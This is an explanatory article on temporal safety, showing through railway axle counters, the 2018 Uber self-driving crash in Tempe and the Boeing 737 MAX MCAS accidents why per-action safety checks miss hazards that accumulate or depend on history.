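# Temporal safety in sequential decisions: why single-step checks miss hazards that develop over time

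## What is a single-step safety check, and which hazards can it miss?

A single-step safety check approves or rejects each action just before a machine carries it out. Designers often add one to machines that act repeatedly, such as a signalling system that admits trains to a stretch of track, a car that adjusts its speed many times a second, a household robot, or a software agent that carries out a long task on someone's computer. Every action in a run can pass the check and the run can still end in harm, because the danger may lie in an earlier event, a running total, the order of events, or a moment after which nobody could have prevented the outcome. Temporal safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with these hazards, which develop over a sequence of steps.

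### Acting in steps

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto divide the world into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. At each numbered time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action, which partly determines the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Steps can be successive decisions of any length rather than equal intervals of time.

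State here means everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. Sutton and Barto assume that the state has the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. They call this "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". If some earlier event still makes a difference, the description of the present is incomplete. In chess, for example, a player may not castle with a king that has already moved, even if it has returned to its starting square, so a photograph of the board is not enough to determine which moves are legal. Adding a note of whether the king and rooks have moved comes much closer.

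An observation, such as the photograph, is the part of the state that sensors or records provide at one moment. The history is the sequence of all observations and actions so far. A monitor is a program that checks whether a running system follows a rule. Its memory is the information it keeps from one step to the next, such as the note about the king.

A hazard is also different from an accident. *System Safety*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, quotes the US military's system safety standard, which defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event, called a mishap. The *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 guide to hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, similarly defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions in the system's surroundings are at their worst. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even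 if the wind carries the gas away from the town. So a run that ended without harm is weak evidence that the safety check worked, since the system may have entered a hazardous state and avoided harm by luck.

### The check and its appeal

A single-step safety check approves or rejects a machine's proposed action using only that action and the current observation. "Single-step" refers to what the check takes as input, not how much computation it does. The rule "do not move the arm while the door is open" and a large neural network that examines a photograph are both single-step checks. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a recent check for robots in which a model receives the proposed action and one image of the target object and its surroundings, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with the type of risk and the hazard.

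Engineers have good reasons to like single-step checks. The checks are fast, because they take the same amount of work at step 1,000 as at step 1. They are also easy to test, because the number of possible observations can be small. Two sensors with two possible readings each produce four observations, and a tester can try a proposed action against all four in a minute. If the verdict depended on the last ten observations, there would be 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, sequences to consider. An investigator who wants to know why a fixed rule approved an action can reproduce the verdict from that action and a single observation.

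A single-step safety check can sometimes be tested without a running machine. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a study of robots controlled by an AI model, tested its safety check on recorded images from the start of each trial. This test needs few resources and is repeatable, but it covers only the first decision. The paper acknowledges that the result leaves open whether the check would stop a hazard that arises midway through a task.

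### A railway section with a sensor at each end

Railways divide track into sections and normally admit one train at a time to each. Suppose a section has wheel sensors only at its entrance and exit. Each sensor reads "train" while a train is passing over it and "no train" otherwise. A single-step check approves a green light at the entrance whenever both sensors read "no train". A four-axle train comes through the section, stopping on the way, and at every step the signaller asks for a green light for the train behind it.

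| Step | Where the train is | Entrance sensor | Exit sensor | Single-step check | Axles inside, by count | Verdict from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet arrived | no train | no train | approve | 0 | approve |
| 1 | Halfway in | train | no train | reject | 2 | reject |
| 2 | Standing inside | no train | no train | **approve** | 4 | **reject** |
| 3 | Halfway out | no train | train | reject | 2 | reject |
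| 4 | Gone | no train | no train | approve | 0 | approve |

At step 2 the check approves a green light into an occupied section, even though both sensors work correctly and the check has followed its rule. Its input is the same as at step 0, when the section was empty, so its output must be the same too. Rewriting the rule does not help, because a version that rejected this pair of readings would keep an empty section closed permanently. The two situations differ because a train entered at step 1, and neither sensor reading at step 2 includes that information.

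An axle counter solves the problem by keeping one number. It adds one for every axle that enters and subtracts one for every axle that leaves:

count now = count before + axles in − axles out

The section is clear only when the count is zero. Each wheel sensor contains two coils, and the electronics compare their signals to determine a wheel's direction, according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer (2015). The counter uses the same two locations as the failed check and detects nothing in the middle of the section. It keeps only the total, because it doesn't need the times at which the axles passed or the number of trains that came through last week.

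A better sensor would also have worked, because whether a check needs memory depends on what its sensors detect as much as on the hazard. In a track circuit, an electric current runs through the rails, and a train's wheels and axles short it out wherever the train stands in the section. Rail Engineer's *Train detection* describes the track circuit as continuous proof that the section is empty, whereas an axle counter relies on events at the two ends. With a track circuit, the observation at step 2 would differ from the observation at step 0, so the simple check would get both right.

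### When the count is wrong or lost

A check that relies on a stored count can also miss hazards. ARTC's *Resetting of Frauscher Axle Counter Systems* (2024), an Australian track owner's standard for one make of equipment, lists three conditions for a "clear" indication to mean that the track is clear: the section was empty at the start, as many axles have left since then as entered, and no rail traffic has entered partway along by a path without a sensor. The counter tests only whether the totals match, and the standard requires the evidence that the track is clear to come from an independent source.

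If the exit sensor misses one of a train's four axles, the count stays at 1 and the empty section shows as occupied, which delays trains but does not cause a collision. If the entrance sensor misses an axle, the count is 3 while the train is inside and reaches zero as the third axle leaves, so the section shows as clear with the last axle still in it. The fourth axle then takes the total to −1, which no real train can produce. Besides "clear" and "occupied", ARTC lists a "disturbed" state for errors. A counter that stores its total in eight bits can hold only 0 to 255, so a train with exactly 256 axles would bring it back to zero.

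A power failure can erase the count. The equipment then has only two "no train" readings, which fit both an empty section and an occupied one, and staff have to reset it. A reset sets the count to zero, whether by human or automatic decision. If a train is standing in the section at that moment, the result is the same false "clear" as at step 2.

ARTC allows several ways to return a section to service. An immediate reset sets the section to clear at once, and the person who carries it out needs independent evidence that the track is empty, such as a track circuit that covers the whole section, a direct inspection, or a train that has run the full length with an authorised person on board who reports on entering and after leaving. A delayed reset takes effect when a timer runs out, unless a sensor detects an axle before then, which cancels the reset. On long single lines, where a technician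 cannot walk the entire section, ARTC allows a sweep train. The section's status changes to "awaiting a sweep train", the next train runs through, and the system restores the section if the same number of axles leave as entered. Meanwhile, the network controller blocks the entrance signal and may lift the block only once the crew has reported that the train is fully out.

Other railways take similar precautions when resetting. RSSB's *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024), a module of the British railway Rule Book, requires the signaller to be sure that the section is clear and to hold the protecting signal at danger before the procedure starts. The signaller must also arrange for someone to examine the line before the procedure ends. The checklist in Sydney Trains' *Axle Counter Track Section Unconditional Reset Assurance* (2021) includes confirmation that the last vehicle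 to enter is "clear and complete". Completeness matters because a train can leave a wagon behind. These precautions replace the missing count with evidence from outside the counter, much of it about which vehicles entered the section and whether they left in full.

### Four ways a hazard develops over time

The train between the sensors belongs to a wider class of cases in which current observations don't reveal a past event. A frying pan just taken off the heat looks the same as a cold one. *SafeBranch* (2026) describes a simulated household in which a robot soaks a paper towel at the sink and then proposes to wipe an electric fan that is switched on. The system checks each proposed action against the simulator's current state and stops the wipe. The hazard could be harder to detect from a single camera image, since a damp paper towel may look much like a dry one.

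Small amounts can also add up. A check that limits every action to an amount *c* still permits a total of *N* × *c* after *N* actions, so a cap of £50 on each purchase allows a program to spend £5,000 in a hundred purchases. A stricter cap alone only slows the growth, but including the running total in the check's input may be enough to fix the problem.

In other cases each step is acceptable on its own, but the steps come in the wrong order or last for the wrong length of time. For example, opening a fuse box is safer after switching off the mains than before. Leveson and Thomas argue in the *STPA Handbook* that nobody can assess an aircraft's brake command without its context. Braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff, and even after landing it can come too late or stop before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI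 agents on long tasks, counts related faults as safety violations, including steps in the wrong order and a skipped check before an irreversible operation. It also counts a memory fault, relying on information from earlier in the run that is now outdated.

A single-step check can also miss a hazard that a robot leaves behind by omitting a necessary step, because each action the robot did take may have been safe. *SafeBranch* therefore adds a second check at the end of the run, which looks for hazards that remain in the final state after the robot has achieved its goal.

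A hazard can also pass a point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the harm. A driver on ice who starts braking only at the stop line is too late to stop there. Even a complete record of the past may not help, because the check also has to work out where the present action leads. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three moments in an unsafe run by an AI agent: the earliest action that reveals preparation for something unsafe, the earliest action that is itself unsafe, and the earliest action that does irreversible harm. They come in that order, though one action can be all three. An attempt at an irreversible operation counts as the third even if the environment later reports that it failed. These labels come from an audit of the complete run, but a check that operates during the run has to decide without seeing the end, and it can prevent the harm only if it reacts before the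 harm is irreversible.

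## What happened when a self-driving car discarded what it had seen?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and kept detecting her until the car hit her. The car never braked for her, partly because its software kept discarding the record of where she had been. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

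### How the software predicted a path

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added radars, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. When the sensors detected an object, the software labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called the tracking history, and an assumed goal. The goal depended on the object's label and location. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of driving along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the SUV's, the software changed its plan.

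When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label and began again, as if the object had just appeared. An object labeled "other" had no assumed goal either. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main report, the software treated such an object's current location as fixed and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's way. At those moments, the prediction was only a single-step check based mainly on the object's present position.

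The software assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that one would cross the road, but only from observed velocity and only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman in Tempe that label.

### From first detection to impact

The woman was walking from the median on the SUV's left towards the right-hand lane, where the SUV was travelling at about 44 mph. To reach that lane, she had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and then the left through lane.

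| Seconds before impact | Label | Earlier positions available? | Predicted path | What the car did about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None; not in the SUV's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | No | Standing still | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | No | Standing still | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the left through lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Only while the label held | Switching between standing still and the left through lane | Nothing |
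| 2.6 | Bicycle | No | Standing still | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left through lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Other | No | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | No | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | – | Unchanged | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

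The SUV slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the 39 mph impact.

The plan at 1.5 seconds shows the effect of the missing history. The software planned to pass on the right, which is reasonable for an object standing still and partly in the lane. The woman was walking from left to right, so the plan led towards where she was about to be, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible. The software registered an emergency at 1.2 seconds because it had relabelled her a bicycle and assumed she would ride along the lane she was in, which by then was the SUV's; it still had not predicted that she would cross.

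In two rows, the software had her earlier positions but still predicted that she would travel along the left through lane. At 3.9 seconds, it had classified her as a vehicle for only 0.3 seconds. Someone walking briskly covers less than two feet in that time, which is little evidence against the assumption that a vehicle follows its lane.

### A crossing speed from two positions

A longer record would have made the crossing much plainer, and the arithmetic needs only two positions. According to the NTSB, the woman was about 10 feet from the median curb at 5.6 seconds and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Taking off the 4-foot bicycle lane and two through lanes of 13.6 feet each gives the distance from the median curb to the near edge of the left through lane:

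51 − 4 − 13.6 − 13.6 = 19.8 feet

Her speed across the road follows from the distance between the two positions and the time between them:

(19.8 − 10) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) = 9.8 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5.76 feet per second

At that speed, she would take about 2.4 seconds to cross the left through lane, so she would reach the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car's data first show her partly in that lane at the same time.

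The prediction could also have been made without knowing the outcome. At 3.9 seconds the SUV was 243 feet from the crash site and moving at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second, so it would arrive in about 3.7 seconds. By then the woman would be 19.8 + 5.76 × 3.7, or about 41 feet, from the median curb, which is inside the SUV's lane (33.4 to 47 feet). Her starting position is approximate, but moving it two feet either way still puts her in the lane when the SUV arrives.

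If the software had kept two of the pedestrian's positions, it would have had evidence of a coming collision 2.7 seconds before it recognised an emergency. The NTSB calculated that a driver who began full braking within 1.9 seconds of that earlier moment could still have stopped before reaching her.

It is less certain that Uber's software would have drawn the right conclusion from the same two positions. The software combined an object's history with an assumed goal, and for an object labeled as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed a goal of traveling along the lane. Keeping the history would have provided evidence of a crossing, but the software would also have had to give that evidence more weight than the label.

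### The operator, the crosswalk and the brakes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, not the lost history. She was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and her final glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

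The investigators found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and failure to guard against complacency in people who supervise automation contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

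The software's failure to account for people crossing away from crosswalks is harder to excuse as an oversight. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported meeting people who crossed mid-block, and the company trained operators for such encounters. If the software had labeled the woman a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted from her velocity that she would cross, but it did not account for the general possibility that people might cross mid-block.

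The software also suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. During that second, it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision when the delay ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. In Tempe, the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

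Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although it started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. Slowing the SUV gave her time to walk clear. Better memory could have prevented this death, but so could other changes that left Uber's tracking as it was.

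### What Uber changed

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the investigators that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path. Braking would have begun more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented it.

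This result shows little about the tracking fix in particular, because NTSB notes that the simulated software contained all of these technical changes and others. Since the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian early on, it may hardly have needed to carry her history from one label to the next. A simulation of the old software with only that ability added would have been a much better test, but the investigators don't describe one.

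### When a label changes today

Manufacturers publish little about how their cars handle a change of label, but the Autoware driving system is open source. Its *multi_object_tracker* runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side for the same object, so the track can survive a switch between those two labels. This is a natural precaution for tracking someone who is pushing a bicycle. The software does the same for cars and larger vehicles.

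The protection may not cover every change of label. Autoware's default settings include a table of which new detections may join which existing tracks. The permitted matches fall into three separate groups, which appear to be unknown objects, vehicles, and two-wheelers together with pedestrians. If that reading is right, every change of label in Tempe would have crossed between groups, because the labels moved between vehicle, other and bicycle. By default, the tracker estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass it on to the rest of the software. Developers can change these settings, so any particular car on the road may be set up differently.

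Even simple trackers have some memory. A Kalman filter, a standard method, predicts an object's next state from its last estimated state, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Motional, a robotaxi developer, says that relying on a single previous state can be too little in complex scenes, and reports that it has seen trackers fail after detection errors or when something blocked the view. The filter's last estimate can summarise a long history, but it has to remain usable when measurements stop or go wrong.

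### Out of sight

In traffic, vans and parked cars often block a self-driving car's view. Autoware gives a track a default lifetime of 1.0 second, and a person walking at the speed of the woman in Tempe needs about 2.6 seconds to pass behind a 15-foot van.

An object can also drop out of detection at very close range. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi owned by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that it stopped again without touching the rider, who had minor injuries from the first collision. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles. The company explained in a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), that a stopped or very slow vehicle might start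 moving "without continuing to detect" a person lying next to it.

The axle counter's approach could help here. If a person has fallen beside the car and no sensor has detected them leaving, the car should stay where it is, even if the latest reading shows nobody there. According to Carrier Management, Zoox's update improved the tracking of nearby pedestrians and kept the vehicle still when someone was close. Zoox maintained that its vehicles were highly unlikely to lose track of a person in this way while moving.

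Evidence about Tesla is more ambiguous. In March 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, stepped up its investigation of crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) refers to further crashes in which the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". Only in the first case did the system have an earlier detection that it could have retained.

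A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 may belong to the second kind. A 9-year-old got out of a car in a queue outside a school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account and does not establish whether the robotaxi's sensors had detected her before she stepped out. If they had not, tracking history would not have helped, and the car could only have allowed for a child emerging from a school queue.

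*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a driving model keeps track of road users once its sensors receive no signal from them. It found that about 30% of road users in nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, were undetectable at any given moment. The standard test leaves these road users out and counts a prediction of a hidden pedestrian as a false alarm, so it penalises a model for correctly keeping track of them.

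The researchers filled in the hidden stretches of each road user's path and compared SparseDrive, an existing model, with a version that carried information about road users forward from one moment to the next. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when a model found road users in the right place without false alarms. On hidden road users, SparseDrive scored 0 and the new version scored 0.249, still well below the new version's 0.421 on visible ones.

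When Papais and colleagues added the memory component but kept the usual training data, the score on hidden road users stayed at zero. Training SparseDrive without the component on extended data, which showed that hidden people still exist, raised the score only to 0.021. Combining the two raised it to 0.126, and further changes accounted for the rest of the improvement. The memory component improved this score only when the model was also trained on the extended data.

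Better memory also improved the planned routes, though by less. The average gap between the planned path and the one the human driver took fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. On 600 samples in which a hidden road user came near the car's path, the collision rate fell from 0.163% to 0.08%, but 0.163% of 600 is about one collision, so the drop is based on very few collisions. The plans were also compared with recordings, so the model's choices could not affect what other road users did next.

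Remembering hidden road users also causes errors, because a hidden person can stop or turn round. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that a remembered road user can drift away from the real one during a long absence, or persist after the real one has gone. Their test is lenient on this point because they filled in the hidden paths by assuming fairly smooth movement. *iSEE* (2026), a study of a model that learns to follow objects out of sight, shows the same problem on video. The remembered position sometimes moved while the object stood still, or stood still while the object moved. A car that relies on such a memory may brake for someone who is no longer there, or drive towards someone whose position it has wrong by a few feet.

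## Why did a limit on each command not limit the total on the Boeing 737 MAX?

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a software function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Each push had a maximum size, and pilots in Boeing's simulator could hold the aircraft against a single one, but nothing in the design limited the combined size of several pushes. MCAS lost the record of its own earlier movements, much as the car in Tempe lost the record of another person's.

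### What one command did

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On the 737 the whole surface pivots, and pilots set its angle, or trim, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. If the trim is wrong, the pilot has to keep pulling, and if it is far enough off, the elevators can't compensate. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, gives the stabilizer's range as 17.1 degrees. A cockpit scale shows its position in one-degree units, with zero being fully nose-down.

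Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, because the MAX's engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than US rules allow. The engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and further forward. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. If that angle passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down, which made the column feel heavier. According to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), the stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees per command, reached in just over nine seconds. The size of a command depended on the angle of attack and the airspeed, but not on where the stabilizer already was.

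Boeing also had to weaken an older protection. On other 737s, a pilot who pulls back on the column interrupts any nose-down trim. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active.

Pilots could still stop a command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or shut off electric trim with two cutout switches. But using the trim switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS issued a new command. KNKT traces this behaviour to an assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim, so that a new command would start from a safe position.

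### More than 20 commands on Lion Air Flight 610

The Lion Air jet left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used the sensor on only one side, which on this flight was the left. The first automatic nose-down command lasted ten seconds. After a second command, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, the stabilizer automatically moved nose-down more than 20 times, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

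KNKT's timeline lists 21 of these commands before the captain handed over control. Together they ran for about 96 seconds, which at MCAS's speed amounts to roughly 26 degrees of nose-down movement, more than the stabilizer's entire range. But the trim fell only from 6.19 units after the first command to 5.4 units at the end, because the captain kept reversing almost all of that movement.

With the flaps up, the pilots' switches move the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. In one exchange, the captain trimmed for eight seconds and recovered 1.6 units. At that rate, he would have needed more than twelve seconds to undo a full MCAS command.

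Shortly before 6:31 a.m. the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention how much he had been trimming, and the first officer had spent much of the flight searching for and reading a checklist. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next command began.

| Seconds after 6:31:00 | Automatic command | Trim after it | First officer's correction | Trim after correction | Pull on the column |
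|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | 3.5 | – |
| 15 | 3 s | – | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9, then 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | – | 93 lb |
| 53 | Running when the recording ended | – | – | – | – |

The certification rules allow a two-handed pull of at most 75 pounds, and only for a short time. By the last correction, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

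### The arithmetic of partial corrections

Suppose every command moves the stabilizer nose-down by *b* degrees and the pilot then moves it back by *r*. After *n* rounds, the stabilizer has moved by

total = *n*(*b* − *r*)

The limit of 2.5 degrees applies only to *b*, the number of degrees each command moves the stabilizer. If *b* is 2.5 and the pilot reverses *r* = 2 degrees each time, the pilot undoes four-fifths of each command, but after ten rounds the stabilizer is still 5 degrees out of position, twice the most that one command can move it. If the elevators can compensate for an error of up to *T* degrees, they can no longer do so once the number of rounds, *n*, is greater than *T*/(*b* − *r*).

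On the real flight, *b* and *r* varied from round to round, but averages show the difference between the two pilots. The captain lost about 0.8 units over 20 commands, or 0.04 each. At that rate, it would have taken about 135 more commands to use up the 5.4 units he had left. The first officer lost 5.1 units over four commands, or nearly 1.3 each. MCAS followed the same rule throughout, and no command in the last minute exceeded the limit.

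MCAS reset only after a pilot used the trim switches. If the sensor had stuck high and the pilot had never touched the switches, MCAS would have issued one command, for a total of *b*. If the pilot fully corrected each command, the total stayed near zero. Brief corrections were the dangerous case, because trim of any duration allowed MCAS to issue another full command. Tests of only no correction and complete correction would therefore have missed the worst outcome, which occurred with partial correction.

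### Why Boeing judged several commands no worse than one

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel convened by the FAA, examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) records Boeing's conclusion that "multiple erroneous MCAS activations were not worse than a single erroneous activation" (Observation O6.9-H). Boeing concluded this because it assumed that the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each activation.

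Given that assumption, the conclusion is correct, because if *r* equals *b* every time, the total is zero however large *n* becomes. But this requires pilots to cancel each command in full. The FAA guidance that Boeing was following, as NTSB quotes it, assumed only that a pilot would act at once to "reduce or eliminate" the extra control force by trimming again or by changing the configuration or flight conditions. A pilot who reduces the force without eliminating it leaves *r* smaller than *b*.

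Boeing's simulator tests were unlikely to show that the assumption was wrong. They never included repeated activation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The NTSB found that the testers moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off. In those conditions, the pilots could counter the failure with the elevators alone, and Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

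Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect and commands have to be larger. Boeing regarded the high-speed case as the critical one and did not revise the safety assessment. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software versions.

A flight the night before the crash gave some evidence that a crew could cope. Different pilots, flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, countered several commands, noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches to turn off electric trim. When the captain turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. Their report to the engineers left out both the cutout and the stick shaker, a stall warning that had vibrated the control column throughout the flight, so the next crew could not learn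 from the aircraft's log what had worked.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to have crews follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included using the cutout switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right one.

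This accident took far fewer commands. The first lasted nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of it. A second began about five seconds after he stopped trimming. He fully reversed the second command, but the uncorrected part of the first remained. The crew then appear to have used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

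About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs, which implies that someone had switched electric trim back on. Five seconds later another automatic command began, and the nose went down. The NTSB describes three automatic commands on this flight, whereas SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four. On either count, a limit on the number of commands would have helped only if it were very low. The trim accumulated as it had on the previous flight, because much of the first command remained uncorrected and there was almost no correction before the last.

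### Sensors, alerts and certification

Accumulation explains how commands of a permitted size became unmanageable, but not why MCAS was issuing them. The probable cause in Ethiopia's final report included repeated nose-down inputs caused by a false angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB disputed other parts of the report. It said that the reading was false because an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

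Both aircraft had a second, working sensor on the other side of the nose. Comparing the two would have revealed a disagreement, which is a good reason to ignore both readings. Reliance on one sensor therefore explains the crashes at least as well as the missing limit on the total does, since without the false reading neither crew would have had anything to correct.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. The replacement sensor had left a repair shop miscalibrated, and the engineers who installed it did not catch the error. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on Lion Air's aircraft because the software tied it to an optional display that only about a fifth of airlines bought. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

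The crew also had many other problems to handle. The stick shaker warned of a stall while the instruments showed a fairly level attitude and a high speed. Airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and air traffic control issued eight heading changes, partly because the pilots had not declared an emergency. Given this workload, the captain's 21 corrections are more surprising than the first officer's failure to continue them.

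Certification could have caught the design flaw earlier. The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated it to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. JATR found that the description of MCAS was scattered over several documents. It concluded that Boeing's submissions would not have made FAA engineers aware of the system's inputs or the limits of its authority. JATR believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

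### What each fix has to remember

The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The gap was far larger on both accident flights, so this change would probably have prevented both crashes without any limit on the total. The new check is close to a single-step check, with a second reading added to the observation and a short timer.

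Two further changes deal with repetition. The first allows MCAS to act only once for each period of high angle of attack. In its simplest form, this rule needs one stored bit to record whether MCAS has already acted. Without that bit, the moments before a first and second command can look identical, because the measured angle is high in both.

The original software must have kept a similar record, because MCAS didn't start again until a pilot used the trim switches. Boeing changed what clears the record, so the angle of attack now has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again, and a pilot's trim only pauses the command. The software also keeps a running total of MCAS's own movement, so a command that resumes after a pause cannot take the total beyond the size of one command, which is at most 2.5 degrees.

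A faulty reading that repeatedly rose above the threshold and fell back could still trigger one command per rise. MCAS normally reverses its command when the angle falls, but a second limit, on the stabilizer's position, does not rely on that reversal. The position already reflects the net effect of every earlier command and correction, as a bank balance reflects every payment. A rule such as "no automatic nose-down trim below 3 units" would therefore be a single-step check that needs no record of *n*, *b* or *r*. With that illustrative figure, the rule would have stopped the automatic trim during the first officer's second command, though this does not establish whether he could have held the aircraft level from there.

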